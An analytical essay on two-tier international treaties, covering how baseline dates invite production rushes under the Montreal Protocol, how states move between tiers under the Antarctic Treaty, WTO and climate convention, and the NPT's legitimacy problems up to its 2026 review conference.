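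A fixed end also made the privilege easier for developed countries to accept. Every country's CFC limit reached zero by 2010, after which the size of its baseline no longer mattered. The HFC schedules stop at 15 or 20 per cent of the baseline, so differences between baselines continue to affect how much each country may use. A developed country with a baseline of 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent may go on using 15 million tonnes a year indefinitely, while a developing country with a baseline of 10 million tonnes keeps 2 million, even if its population is larger.

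## Choosing the reference date, and the rush to beat it

A country's HFC baseline will affect its allowance for as long as the Montreal Protocol lasts, so it matters which years go into it. Nobody can change what happened in past years, but choosing them favors whoever used or owned the most. Choosing future years lets governments and companies produce more, buy more or build faster before the period ends. The 1967 date in the NPT had already passed when the superpowers published it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol nearly always chose future years for developing countries.

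### What an extra tonne was worth

In 1987 developing countries learned that their CFC baseline would be their average use in 1995–97. Suppose a country far below the ceiling of 0.3 kg per person used 10 kilotonnes (10,000 tonnes) more than it needed in each of those three years, or 30 in all. Its baseline would rise by 10 kilotonnes. The freeze, from July 1999 to the end of 2004, would then let it use 55 kilotonnes more over five and a half years. The 50 per cent limit would add 10 in 2005–06, and the 15 per cent limit 4.5 in 2007–09. The total is 69.5 kilotonnes, or 2.3 tonnes of extra allowance for each extra tonne used in 1995–97.

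CFC imports counted as consumption even if they stayed in storage, so a government could let importers stockpile CFCs in 1997 and keep both the stock and the higher limit.

The ceiling limited some countries much more than others. A country of 50 million people could not have a baseline above 15 kilotonnes, so if it already used 12, it could raise its baseline by only 3. A country of a billion people had a ceiling of 300 kilotonnes, so if its people used little, it could inflate its baseline by far more.

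The table repeats the calculation for later chemicals. The schedules come from Article 5 as UNEP publishes it, except for the first HCFC rule, which comes from *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. Each row assumes 10 extra units in every baseline year.

| Rule for developing countries | Baseline years | Extra use | Extra permitted use | Permission per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
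| CFCs | 1995–97 | 30 | 69.5 | 2.3 |
| HCFCs, as agreed in 1995 | 2015 | 10 | 240 | 24 |
| HCFCs, as revised in 2007 | 2009–10 | 20 | 116 | 5.8 |
| HFCs, most countries | 2020–22 | 30 | 164 by 2044, then 2 a year | 5.5 by 2044 |
| HFCs, ten later countries | 2024–26 | 30 | 160 by 2046, then 1.5 a year | 5.3 by 2046 |

The 1995 rule for HCFCs was by far the most generous to anyone who planned ahead. It based the limit on a single year, announced that year twenty years in advance, and required no cuts between the freeze in 2016 and the end date in 2040. Averaging over several years makes it more expensive to inflate the baseline, but the length of the schedule also matters. The CFC and HFC rules both use three-year averages, yet the reward for inflating the baseline is more than twice as large under the HFC rule, because the CFC limit reached zero within eleven years of the freeze.

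These ratios overstate the profit, because the extra units cost money and a permission is worth nothing to a country that has no use for it.

### Evidence from CFCs

Even a past date can prompt a rush if people expect it. Developed countries' CFC baseline was their 1986 level, a year that had ended before the protocol opened for signature in September 1987. But in March 1985 the 43 states meeting in Vienna had agreed to negotiate a binding agreement in 1987, so producers could guess that any cuts would start from recent output.

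Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, looked for signs that producers acted on this. World production of the two main CFCs fell by an average of 3.5 per cent a year from 1974 to 1982, then grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1983 to 1987. Their model treats the United States and the other producers, mainly in Western Europe and Japan, as two players who each set their output partly in response to the other's. It also allows for economic growth and the price of oil, from which CFCs are made.

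The other producers made 1.06 tonnes more for each extra American tonne in 1958–74, and 1.78 tonnes more in 1983–87. The American response to each extra foreign tonne fell from 0.84 to 0.58 tonnes between the same periods. The economists estimate that these changes added a net 200,000 tonnes in the four years before the treaty, about 1 per cent of all the CFCs ever produced.

That number probably overstates the rush, because it compares 1983–87 with 1958–74 and most of the change abroad came in between. The foreign response had already reached 1.69 tonnes in 1975–82, before negotiations had properly begun. Auffhammer and colleagues attribute that increase to foreign producers taking markets that American companies were losing because of the 1978 US ban on inessential aerosols. Only the small further rise to 1.78 fits the timing of the talks. The study also uses thirty annual observations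 and could not separate one foreign country from another, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The American figures point to another drawback of a recent baseline. The United States had cut its use of CFCs early, so its 1986 output was lower than it would otherwise have been, and it had to make its percentage cuts from that lower level. A government that expects a treaty therefore has a reason to put off voluntary cuts until after the baseline year.

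There is much less evidence about developing countries' CFC baselines. A briefing by a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency's *An Early Freeze to Stop the Warming* (2007), includes a chart of one country's CFC consumption with a "conspicuous 'bump'" shortly before and during 1995–97. The country is unnamed, but it was a fairly small user, since the chart's scale stops at 2,500 tonnes. The group was then arguing for an earlier HCFC baseline. The chart shows that baseline inflation was possible, and perhaps that it happened once.

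### HCFCs and HFCs

The briefing proposed that developing countries freeze HCFCs in 2008 at their 2007 level. It estimated that producers already had up to twice the capacity they needed for their reported output, and that China's capacity alone exceeded world production in 2005. It also calculated that setting the baseline and the freeze three years earlier would avoid 1.1 million tonnes of HCFCs. The parties met in Montreal in 2007 and compromised. Their decision, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I*, replaced the 2015 baseline with the average of 2009 and 2010, which left producers about two years to expand. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Montreal Adjustment*, the new schedule as a whole lowered developing countries' HCFC emissions by 58 per cent.

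It would be hard to show how much of the growth before 2010 was a rush, because some factories had good reason to produce more even if their owners didn't care about baselines. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, some factories making HCFC-22 could earn carbon credits by destroying its by-product, HFC-23. The Environmental Investigation Agency reported that the credits brought in up to ten times what the destruction cost, and more than the HCFC-22 sold for.

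The trade press described the rush to build HFC plants while it was happening. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) said that some producers had sped up construction to have their plants ready before the 2020–22 baseline years and compete for larger quotas. It listed new capacity of 80,000 tonnes a year for HFC-32, 60,000 for HFC-125 and 30,000 for HFC-134a. Producers had learned from HCFCs that prices rise sharply once quotas make a refrigerant scarce, so a large quota is valuable for years.

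The Chinese government stepped in only when two of the three baseline years were almost over. On 28 December 2021 it froze new capacity for five of the most widely used HFCs, two years before the treaty required a freeze on production, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies.

China's baseline for HFC consumption was about 900 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to VASA's *China's HFC emissions exceed 20 per cent of global total*. It consumed 769.4 million tonnes in 2023, according to Climate Control News' *HFC emissions still rising*. China could therefore consume about 17 per cent more in the first year of its "freeze" than it had the year before.

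That gap may not be the result of a rush, because the HFC formula also includes a share of the HCFC baseline. Negotiators set that share at 65 per cent because developing countries had to cut HCFCs only to that level by 2020, and the negotiators assumed that none would cut faster. Many did, some to zero, with money from the Multilateral Fund. The Green Cooling Initiative's *Risks to environmental integrity of the Paris Agreement* (2021) concludes that these countries have "severely overestimated" HFC baselines. They got an allowance for replacing chemicals they had already given up. This at least avoids penalising early action, as the 1986 CFC baseline did, but it makes the limits looser than they appear.

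The United Arab Emirates belongs to the group whose baseline years are 2024–26. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the 98th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026), it reported 149 million tonnes of HFC consumption for 2024. That was the second-highest figure of any developing country and over 20 per cent more than India and Brazil combined. The agency calls the growth extraordinary. We can't tell from one year's figure whether importers were stocking up or the country was buying a lot of air conditioners because of its hot climate, but every tonne counts towards the baseline in either case.

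### India's two deadlines

India is in the same group. In January 2026 an analyst asked Ashish Bharat Ram, the chairman of SRF, one of India's largest refrigerant makers, about the last year of the baseline period. He answered that "we have to maximize production this year" (SRF Limited, *Q3 & 9M FY26 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). He would not discuss the company's capacity, because he considered it part of a strategy to create a baseline. He put Indian demand for HFC-32 at 17,000–18,000 tonnes a year and said that the industry's capacity was substantially higher, with the surplus going abroad. Exports raise India's production baseline but not its separate consumption baseline.

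New producers were also arriving. Stallion India Fluorochemicals planned to open an HFC-32 plant in 2026, according to gasworld's *India chemical firm targets rising refrigerant demand with $14m gas plant*. An investor on the SRF call said Tanfac was planning 20,000 tonnes of capacity for the last quarter of 2026. Even at full output for those three months, such a plant would make 5,000 tonnes, adding less than 1,700 to India's three-year average.

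Bharat Ram thought that a company that had produced nothing in 2024–26 would get no quota from 2028, so the newcomers were wasting their money. That would suit SRF, which would have fewer competitors. The government's position is less clear. In April 2026, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change told permitting authorities in *Restriction for production of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) while granting environmental clearance* (2026) that new HFC plants must start production by 31 December 2027. The ministry will then set up a production permit system that takes account of the capacity operating on 1 January 2028.

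The treaty sets India's limit from what the country did up to the end of 2026, but companies may get their shares partly according to what they have running a year later. A factory that opens in 2027 cannot raise India's limit, but it might take part of SRF's share. Governments that agree on a reference period that has already ended can thus restart the rush at home when they divide up the national limit.

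### Half-built ships and half-explored seabed

A past date causes a different problem for things that were nearly finished at the time. At the Washington Naval Conference, which opened in November 1921, the United States proposed that the main naval powers stop building battleships and scrap those still under construction. The ships to be scrapped included Japan's new battleship, the *Mutsu*. Japan refused to give her up, insisting that she was complete because its navy had commissioned her a few weeks earlier.

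By the usual account, the other powers accepted the exemption and took compensation. Under the treaty signed in February 1922, Japan scrapped an older ship in place of the *Mutsu*. The United States completed two battleships that it had offered to scrap, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones, though both countries also had to scrap older ships. The American proposal had set ceilings of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. The treaty raised these to 525,000 and 315,000, which kept the ratio of 5:5:3. Each navy cared about its strength compared with the others, so the dispute over one ship led to four more.

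In 1982 the UN conference on the law of the sea used spending to decide who would get early rights to deep-seabed sites. Several governments and mining consortia had already paid for expeditions to find metal-rich nodules there, and they wanted protection under the new rules. A resolution adopted with the Convention on the Law of the Sea offered "pioneer investors" the exclusive right to explore a site and priority when mining began. To qualify, an applicant had to have spent at least $30 million by 1 January 1983, with at least a tenth of that spent on surveying a particular area. Developing states had two more years to reach that amount.

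The conference adopted the resolution in April 1982, so an applicant who had spent nothing had about eight months to qualify. That was enough time for a company close to the threshold to reach it, but probably too little for anyone starting from scratch. A spending threshold is also easier to check than whether a ship is finished, which governments can dispute if its guns have yet to be fitted. Auditors can usually agree on whether a company has spent $30 million, even if they dispute what the money was for.

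### Setting the date

If a treaty needs a reference date, the surest way to discourage a rush is to announce the date only after it has passed. The date also has to fall before people began to expect an agreement, which may be years earlier if negotiations are public. The Kyoto Protocol measured most developed countries' cuts from 1990, seven years before its adoption. However, old figures fit present needs badly, and a country that has grown quickly since the reference date will object.

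If the baseline period has to be in the future, it should begin soon. Averaging over several years helps, particularly if one of them is already over. In December 1995 the parties to the Montreal Protocol chose 1995–98 as the baseline for methyl bromide in developing countries, when it was too late to change the first year much. A ceiling, such as the 0.3 kg per person for CFCs, limits how much a country can gain by inflating its baseline, but only if the country is near the ceiling, and the HFC formula has none. Steep later cuts reduce the gain for every country. A government can also stop new construction before the period starts. China did this too late, and India plans to do it a year after its period ends.

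Baselines need a procedure for correcting mistakes too. Madagascar asked to have its 2009 HCFC figure halved, from 33 weighted tonnes to 16.5, and its baseline fell from 24.9 to 16.6, according to UNEP. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat says four parties have asked to revise their HFC baseline data. But the procedure depends on governments reporting their own errors, and a government whose error gives it a higher limit has little reason to report it.

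A reference date set in the past disadvantages newcomers with real plans. A company that has ordered equipment for a factory opening next year looks the same in last year's figures as one that never intended to build anything. Negotiators can't consult the company without revealing the date and starting the rush, so they exclude it without hearing its case. The same happens to a country that would have built up an industry in five years' time and may not know it yet.

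An exception for projects already under way can solve part of this problem. The Montreal Protocol's exception for unfinished factories also required that national legislation had provided for them before 1987. Without a second condition of that kind, people could use paperwork to qualify even when the date was set too early for anyone to beat. The dispute over whether China had agreed to supply Pakistan's reactors before China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 illustrates this risk. The seabed rule allowed developing states two extra years, accepting the risk of a rush so that poorer countries had some chance to qualify.

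## How states change tier, and what happens when a list cannot be revised

A country that misses a reference date may still join the group it wants if the treaty lets members change groups. The NPT allows this only by amendment, which each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto. Many other agreements sort states by something that can change, such as income, chemical use or scientific research. Negotiators can let a formula, a vote of the members or the state itself determine when a state changes groups.

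### The Montreal Protocol's developing countries

The Montreal Protocol uses both a formula and decisions by its members. At their first meeting, the parties agreed on a list of developing countries. UNEP's *Proposal by South Africa to be Classified as a Party* (1997), a background note for the parties, explains how other countries joined the list. Turkey applied in 1991, and the parties accepted it because the World Bank, the UN's development programme and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, all classed it as developing. The parties also asked a working group to write criteria for later applicants. The working group recommended having no criteria, and from 1992 the parties considered each application separately. They accepted Georgia in 1996 on much the same evidence as they had for Turkey.

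The consumption limit of 0.3 kg per person a year left less to judgement. In 1993 it excluded Cyprus, Kuwait, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as UNEP's *Decision V/4* records. At the same meeting the parties moved Malta and Bahrain into the developing tier because their figures were under the limit. The six excluded countries could still qualify by reporting lower figures, and all of them eventually did. Singapore, with a little over three million people, had to show use below roughly 1,000 weighted tonnes. The limit therefore gave some countries a reason to cut their use early, since doing so allowed them to delay later cuts.

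Under rules the parties adopted in 1994, late entrants could use only what remained of the ten-year delay, so a country that entered in 1997 had about two years before the CFC freeze. The parties urged most of these countries not to ask the Multilateral Fund to pay for their national programmes. A government could correct its figures for a given year, but UNEP notes that the correction could not change the country's classification for that year. This made it harder to change tier by revising the figures.

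South Africa negotiated over its tier. It joined in 1990 as a developed country, so it faced the earlier CFC deadline and paid about 3 million rand a year into the fund. Its Ministry of Environmental Affairs and Tourism (1997) complained that the index behind this classification "did not take the majority of South Africans into account". The government applied to change tier in 1997, three years after the end of apartheid. It pointed out that its consumption had been under the limit when it joined and that other environmental treaties treated it as a developing country.

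To win the support of all the parties, South Africa promised not to go back to chemicals it had already phased out, and not to ask the fund to pay for duties that developed countries had accepted before that meeting (UNEP's *Decision IX/27*). In return, South Africa stopped paying into the fund, and its farmers got five more years to replace methyl bromide, according to the ministry. When the parties agreed on faster HCFC cuts in 2007, they let South Africa claim money for them, since these were new duties for every developing country (UNEP's *Decision XIX/7*). The change of tier therefore mainly affected South Africa's future obligations.

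Fewer states have left the tier. UNEP's index *Decisions on definitions and classification* lists five that did, all at their own request: Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia. All five joined the European Union between 2004 and 2013, and EU law requires every member to phase out these chemicals faster than the developing-country schedule does, so leaving the tier added little to their obligations. Romania took on full duties on 1 January 2008, a year after it joined the EU, according to UNEP's *Decision XIX/19*.

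The index lists no case since 1993 in which the parties removed a country that wanted to stay. South Korea and Singapore were still in the developing tier in 2014, according to the list that FindLaw reproduces. Bahrain, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates later got the easiest HFC terms at Kigali. By December 2025 the tier had 147 countries, about three-quarters of the protocol's members, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2025).

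### A vote for research in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has voting and non-voting members. The twelve original signatories have a permanent right to take part in the meetings that govern the continent. A state that joined later has this right only "during such times" as it shows its interest in Antarctica by doing substantial scientific research there. The treaty gives two examples, setting up a station and sending an expedition, but does not define how much research is substantial or specify who decides.

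Read literally, the Antarctic Treaty let a state that did the research vote without anyone's approval. *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty* (Pannatier, 1994) describes how the existing voters rejected that reading when Poland became the first state to apply, in 1977. They agreed that an applicant must send details of its research to the United States, which keeps the treaty's documents. The voting states then meet within twelve months, and all of them must agree that the applicant qualifies. Poland, which had joined the treaty in 1961, got its vote in 1977.

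Officially, the voting states only acknowledge that a state has met the test, but in practice they usually wanted to see a permanent station, which is expensive for a developing country. Uruguay, Peru and Ecuador each built one and won admission with the backing of Argentina and Chile, although Pannatier calls the quality of their research questionable. The voting states turned Ecuador down in 1989. It set up a station in March 1990 and gained a vote that November.

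India and Brazil became voting members of the Antarctic Treaty in September 1983, though neither had a station in Antarctica and India had joined the treaty only 24 days earlier. The existing voting members had a political reason to admit them. Malaysia had begun to challenge the treaty in 1982, and other governments were asking why so few states should run a continent. *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that Singapore's UN ambassador, Tommy Koh, conceded that the treaty had worked well but questioned its secret meetings and its two classes of member. An American diplomat told the newspaper that the treaty group had to relax its rules and open up further.

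In November 1983 Malaysia and seven other states sponsored a draft resolution on the *Question of Antarctica* (1983) in the UN General Assembly, which then discussed the subject every year. Antigua and Barbuda, another sponsor, later told the Assembly that an "exclusive club" should not manage Antarctica. In 1986 the Assembly called on the voting states to exclude South Africa, then under apartheid, and to stop negotiating rules for mining (vLex's *Question of Antarctica reviewed for fourth time* (1987)). South Africa kept its vote because an original signatory's right to vote doesn't depend on its conduct.

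The voting group grew from 14 states in early 1983 to 26 at the end of 1990. Pannatier treats the admission of India and Brazil as the voters' answer to their critics. Some of the later growth probably had more to do with minerals, since a state that expected mining would want a say in the rules. In 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining, and growth slowed sharply. Bulgaria gained a vote in 1998, Ukraine in 2004 and the Czech Republic in 2014, bringing the total to 29, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Parties*.

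The voting members also let the other members attend their meetings from 1983, without a say in decisions, and made this permanent two years later. *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica* describes how Malaysia shifted over the following two decades from challenging the treaty to working with the states that run it. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 and still has no vote.

The words "during such times" imply that a state that stops its research will lose its vote. Yet every acceding state that could vote in 1994 could still vote in 2026. Perhaps they all kept up enough research, but the treaty has no regular review to check whether they did.

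### Canada and Belarus

No state has gained a vote under the Antarctic Treaty since 2014, although several have applied. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) explains how the applications became tied to the war in Ukraine. Belarus applied in 2019 and supported Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine, which has a vote, has blocked Belarus's application. Canada applied in 2021, and Russia and China have blocked it, according to Daily Maverick (2026).

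Russia's stated objection is that Canada has no research station of its own in Antarctica and no fully developed national programme. Neither is a formal requirement, but the word "substantial" is vague enough to support the objection. Governments also doubted whether Belarus published enough accessible research or worked enough with countries other than Russia. These may be real weaknesses, but nobody can separate them from the politics, because a state that blocks an applicant for political reasons can cite them instead. In 2024 the meeting's official report mentioned "current political circumstances" as a reason for the lack of agreement on Belarus, which Ferrada says had not happened before.

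Japan, which hosted the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, asked governments to judge each application separately. They still could not agree on Canada, Belarus or Türkiye, and the *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) encouraged all three to keep trying. The next meeting is in South Korea in May 2027. Canada joined the treaty in 1988, so by then it will have been a member without a vote for 39 years.

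### Choosing one's own status at the WTO

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) decide for themselves whether they are developing countries. The status gives them longer deadlines and lighter duties under many WTO agreements. Other members can challenge a country's use of a particular provision, but the WTO has no general test for the status. South Korea and Singapore long claimed it.

Self-declaration gives a country less than it seems to, because a state that joins later has to negotiate its terms. China calls itself developing, but to join in 2001 it had to agree with its trading partners to limit certain farm subsidies to 8.5 per cent of the value of production. The usual limit is 10 per cent for developing countries and 5 per cent for developed ones.

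Countries seldom give up developing-country status without pressure. In 2019, when the United States was threatening to stop treating wealthier WTO members as developing, South Korea said it would not seek special treatment in future negotiations, but it kept the treatment it already had. Such a promise is easier to make than a formal change of tier because it takes nothing away from farmers or firms that rely on the existing terms.

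The WTO uses the UN's list of least developed countries to identify its poorest members. A committee of experts reviews the list every three years against thresholds for income, health and education, and economic vulnerability. A country normally has to pass two of the three at two reviews in a row before the committee recommends that it leave the list. This protects a country from losing its benefits after one good harvest or a brief rise in commodity prices. After the recommendation, the country usually gets several years to prepare for leaving. Botswana was the first to leave, in 1994.

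The UN has a reliable test for when a country leaves its list of least developed countries, but the benefits of being listed can still last much longer than first agreed. The WTO's agreement on patents and other intellectual property, TRIPS, gave the least developed members until 2006 to apply most of its rules. It also requires WTO members to extend the delay if these countries make a properly reasoned request. The members have extended it three times, to 2013, 2021 and 2034. The delay has grown from ten years to 38, although a country loses it on leaving the UN's list. The extensions may well be justified, since many of these countries are still very poor, but nobody planning in 1995 could have relied on the original date.

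### The climate convention's annexes

The 1992 UN climate convention sorts countries into tiers by listing them in annexes. Annex I lists the countries that were rich in 1992, plus Russia and other formerly communist countries in Europe. These countries had to take the lead in limiting emissions. Annex II is a shorter list of those that also had to help pay for climate measures in developing countries. Countries outside Annex I got lighter duties. Mexico and South Korea joined the OECD in the mid-1990s but stayed off both lists.

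The drafters provided for revision in Article 4.2(f), which required the parties to review the lists by the end of 1998 but allowed a country to be added only with its own approval. At the Kyoto conference in December 1997, the parties deleted Czechoslovakia, which no longer existed, and added countries including Croatia, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Liechtenstein and Monaco, all of which had agreed (UNFCCC's *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention*). The review therefore updated the European entries but added no large developing economy.

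The Kyoto Protocol, adopted at the same conference, set binding emission limits only for countries in the heavier tier. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that limited American emissions without setting commitments for developing countries in the same period. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and in 2001 President George W. Bush cited the exemption of China and India when he rejected it. By about 2006 China was emitting more carbon dioxide each year than any other country.

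India and China had a strong case for lighter duties. Their emissions per person were far below American ones, and rich countries had caused most of the warming by then. A list that could change might also have taken this into account, for example by moving a country to heavier duties once its emissions per person passed an agreed level. But governments could have used such a formula to estimate roughly when they would have to move, and the fastest-growing countries had little reason to accept one.

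The parties to the 2015 Paris Agreement stopped using the annexes to decide who must limit emissions. Every country sets its own target, submits a new one every five years and should make each more ambitious than the last. This brought the United States, China and India into the same arrangement, though the United States has since left it twice. It also removed the negotiated limits that had caused the argument over tiers. Countries must submit a target, but the agreement does not legally oblige them to meet it. Developed countries still have to provide finance, but the agreement does not define "developed", so countries continue to argue over who should pay.

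### Forty-four ratifications

The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests uses a list for a different purpose. It cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. The list covers the states that took part in the final negotiations in Geneva and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. It was meant to include every country that might be able to build a bomb, so that none had to give up testing while a capable rival could still test.

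Any one of the 44 can therefore keep the treaty from entering into force. India objected to this condition in 1996 and has never signed. Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed either, and the United States and China have signed without ratifying. A country can also withdraw its ratification, as Russia did in 2023 after ratifying in 2000.

The parties can't solve the problem by shortening the list, because they can amend the treaty only after it takes effect. States that have ratified may hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but they cannot waive a missing one. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because its entry-into-force rule counted ratifying states' shares of world consumption and named no countries.

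The ban has still had some effect. Its organisation has built a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions, and most nuclear-armed states have observed their own testing moratoriums. But the treaty's on-site inspections cannot be used until it enters into force.

### Whose agreement a move needs

| Arrangement | What moves a state | Whose agreement it needs | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, into the developing tier | Low consumption and a developing economy | The meeting of the parties, for disputed cases | Many entries, including all six countries kept out in 1993 |
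| Montreal Protocol, out of it | The state's own request | The state and the meeting | Five countries, all now in the EU |
| Antarctic vote | Substantial research | Every state that has a vote | 17 later members, none since 2014 |
| WTO developing status | The state's own announcement | The state | Few have given it up |
| UN list of least developed countries | Thresholds passed at two reviews | UN bodies | Slow but regular |
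| Climate convention, Annex I | Amendment of the list | The state and the other parties | Mostly small European states |
| Test-ban list | Nothing before the treaty takes effect | Not applicable | None |

A list is hard to change when the states that benefit from it must approve the change. Under the Antarctic Treaty, the states that already have a vote can refuse to admit new voting members. Under the climate convention, countries with lighter duties can refuse to take on heavier ones. A state seeking a privilege can offer something in return, as South Africa did in 1997, but it is much harder to find something to offer a state that is being asked to give one up.

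A measurable test leaves less room for political vetoes. Canada would be in a better position if the Antarctic Treaty required, for example, a set number of researchers for a set number of seasons. But the test has to measure whatever justifies the privilege. The Montreal Protocol's extra time was meant for poor countries, but its test measured chemical use. Singapore could bring its use under the limit while remaining richer than many countries with heavier obligations.

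Reviews work better when they recur. The climate convention's 1998 review deadline fell about eight years before China became the largest emitter, so even a review with real powers might have left China in the same tier. The UN's reviews every three years can identify countries whenever they cross the thresholds, and requiring a country to pass two reviews in a row keeps one near the line from moving back and forth between tiers.

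If the other members move a state into a tier it dislikes and it has no veto, it can usually still leave the treaty. The best time to get its consent is probably when it joins, while it is still far from the threshold and the extra duties look distant. It would have to agree then to the test and the dates, and accept that it will not be asked again. Even so, a later government that finds the duties more burdensome than its predecessor expected may prefer to withdraw.

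A common end point also helps. South Korea was probably in the wrong tier for CFCs by the late 1990s, but the mistake stopped mattering in 2010 without anyone having to correct the list.

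## What a two-tier treaty costs in legitimacy

Malaysia opposed the permanent extension of the NPT in 1995, yet it has stayed in the treaty and never built a bomb. Compliance means doing what a treaty requires, whatever the reason. A government that thinks a treaty unjust may still comply because it fears a rival, relies on an ally or wants to buy a reactor. A treaty is legitimate to the extent that governments think they ought to follow it apart from such reasons.

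A treaty can last a long time even if its members comply without seeing it as legitimate, but somebody has to keep supplying the threats and rewards. Its members are also less likely to do more than the text requires.

Nobody can observe a government's beliefs, so the evidence has to come from its conduct. Governments that doubt a treaty's legitimacy might refuse to join, resist new duties, block agreement at meetings, write a rival treaty or leave. All five have happened with the NPT, though other motives often explain them at least as well.

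### Refusing to join, and refusing more inspections

Of the three nuclear-armed states that never joined the NPT, India complained most about the treaty's fairness. In 1998, a few months after India tested its weapons, Jaswant Singh published an essay that accused the nuclear powers of "nuclear apartheid". Singh was an adviser to the prime minister and soon became foreign minister. He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five recognised powers safer.

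The comparison with apartheid is inexact, because the NPT classifies states by something they did, and no state has to join. But a state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 can never qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, just as a person cannot change the circumstances of their birth.

India's refusal is still weak evidence that unfairness kept a country out of the treaty. India also feared China, and Singh was defending tests that his government had just carried out. In 2008 India accepted an exemption for itself alone, which suggests that it objected more to its own place in the system than to the existence of tiers. Pakistan stayed out because India did, and Israel relied on its weapons for security.

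Governments that have joined a two-tier treaty can still refuse further duties. The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, after its inspectors had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. The NPT does not require the protocol, so each state decides whether to adopt it. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil ruled out new restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Egypt has refused to sign the protocol while Israel remains outside the NPT. Brazil also had centrifuge designs to protect and plans for a nuclear-powered submarine, so it may have argued from fairness partly because it was convenient.

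Brazil and Egypt belong to the New Agenda Coalition, six governments that press the nuclear powers to disarm. The other four (Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) accepted the protocol's stricter inspections, as most NPT members have. So states that resent the nuclear powers don't necessarily resist inspections. But Brazil's refusal matters more than one country's refusal usually would, because Brazil can enrich uranium and most states that accepted the protocol cannot.

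### The failure of May 2026

The NPT review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed document. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed Middle East meeting. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant (Flatoff and Kimball 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

Diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks on the 2026 draft, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. Paragraph 15 contained the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded there was no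 consensus and never put the draft forward for adoption. He called paragraph 15 "a very important reason" for the impasse but said there were difficulties with more than one section.

The United States then proposed adopting the section on improving the review process as a separate decision. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), Japan supported this, but China called it selective and Russia also opposed it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds Iran to the countries that blocked the proposal.

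The five nuclear-weapon states agreed on very little at the conference, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. They removed a call to begin disarmament negotiations, and even wording that would have made discussions urgent. The only request to them in the final text was for "constructive dialogue", described as potentially helpful to future arms control discussions. The principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons also disappeared. China had made much the same point in 1995.

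The non-nuclear states did win some arguments. Despite American opposition, they kept a passage on the need for the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the test ban treaty. The draft also provided for the next review conference to discuss the reports that the nuclear-weapon states write about their own conduct.

The dispute over Iran was therefore the immediate cause of the failure, and the two-tier structure explains more about the draft's contents than about why it failed. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final version. The New Agenda Coalition complained that the nuclear powers had been inflexible while many non-nuclear states had been considerably flexible. Without the dispute over Iran, the conference might well have adopted a document that did very little to address the complaint about disarmament. Chatham House thinks the conference might have failed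 anyway, since the texts on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia were also in dispute.

Agreement at a review conference is therefore a poor measure of legitimacy. The treaty had the same two tiers in 1985, 2000 and 2010, when the conferences did reach agreement. In 1985 the superpowers' arsenals were near their Cold War peak, yet Washington and Moscow worked together to get a consensus. Relations among the great powers seem to explain the results better than the constant grievance over the tiers, although unkept promises may make that grievance harder to set aside each time.

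The quarrel over Iran was also partly about the NPT's two tiers. Iran's supporters pointed out that two nuclear-armed states had bombed the inspected facilities of a non-nuclear state. The NPT does not forbid such an attack, and the 1995 security pledges cover only the use of nuclear weapons.

The five also disagree about what is fair among themselves. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, argues that none of them can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI, the duty to negotiate on disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Kimball, an arms control campaigner, wants all five to freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. The freeze would set another cutoff date, and it would favour the United States and Russia. China is expanding a smaller arsenal and has already rejected an American proposal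 for talks among the five. Its disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, called the proposal an attempt to shift American responsibilities onto others.

### A treaty with one rule for everyone

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons comes closest to being a rival to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A UN conference adopted it in July 2017, and it took effect in January 2021. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, with no permanent exception for states that already have them. A nuclear-armed state may join before it has disarmed, but it must then destroy its weapons on an agreed timetable.

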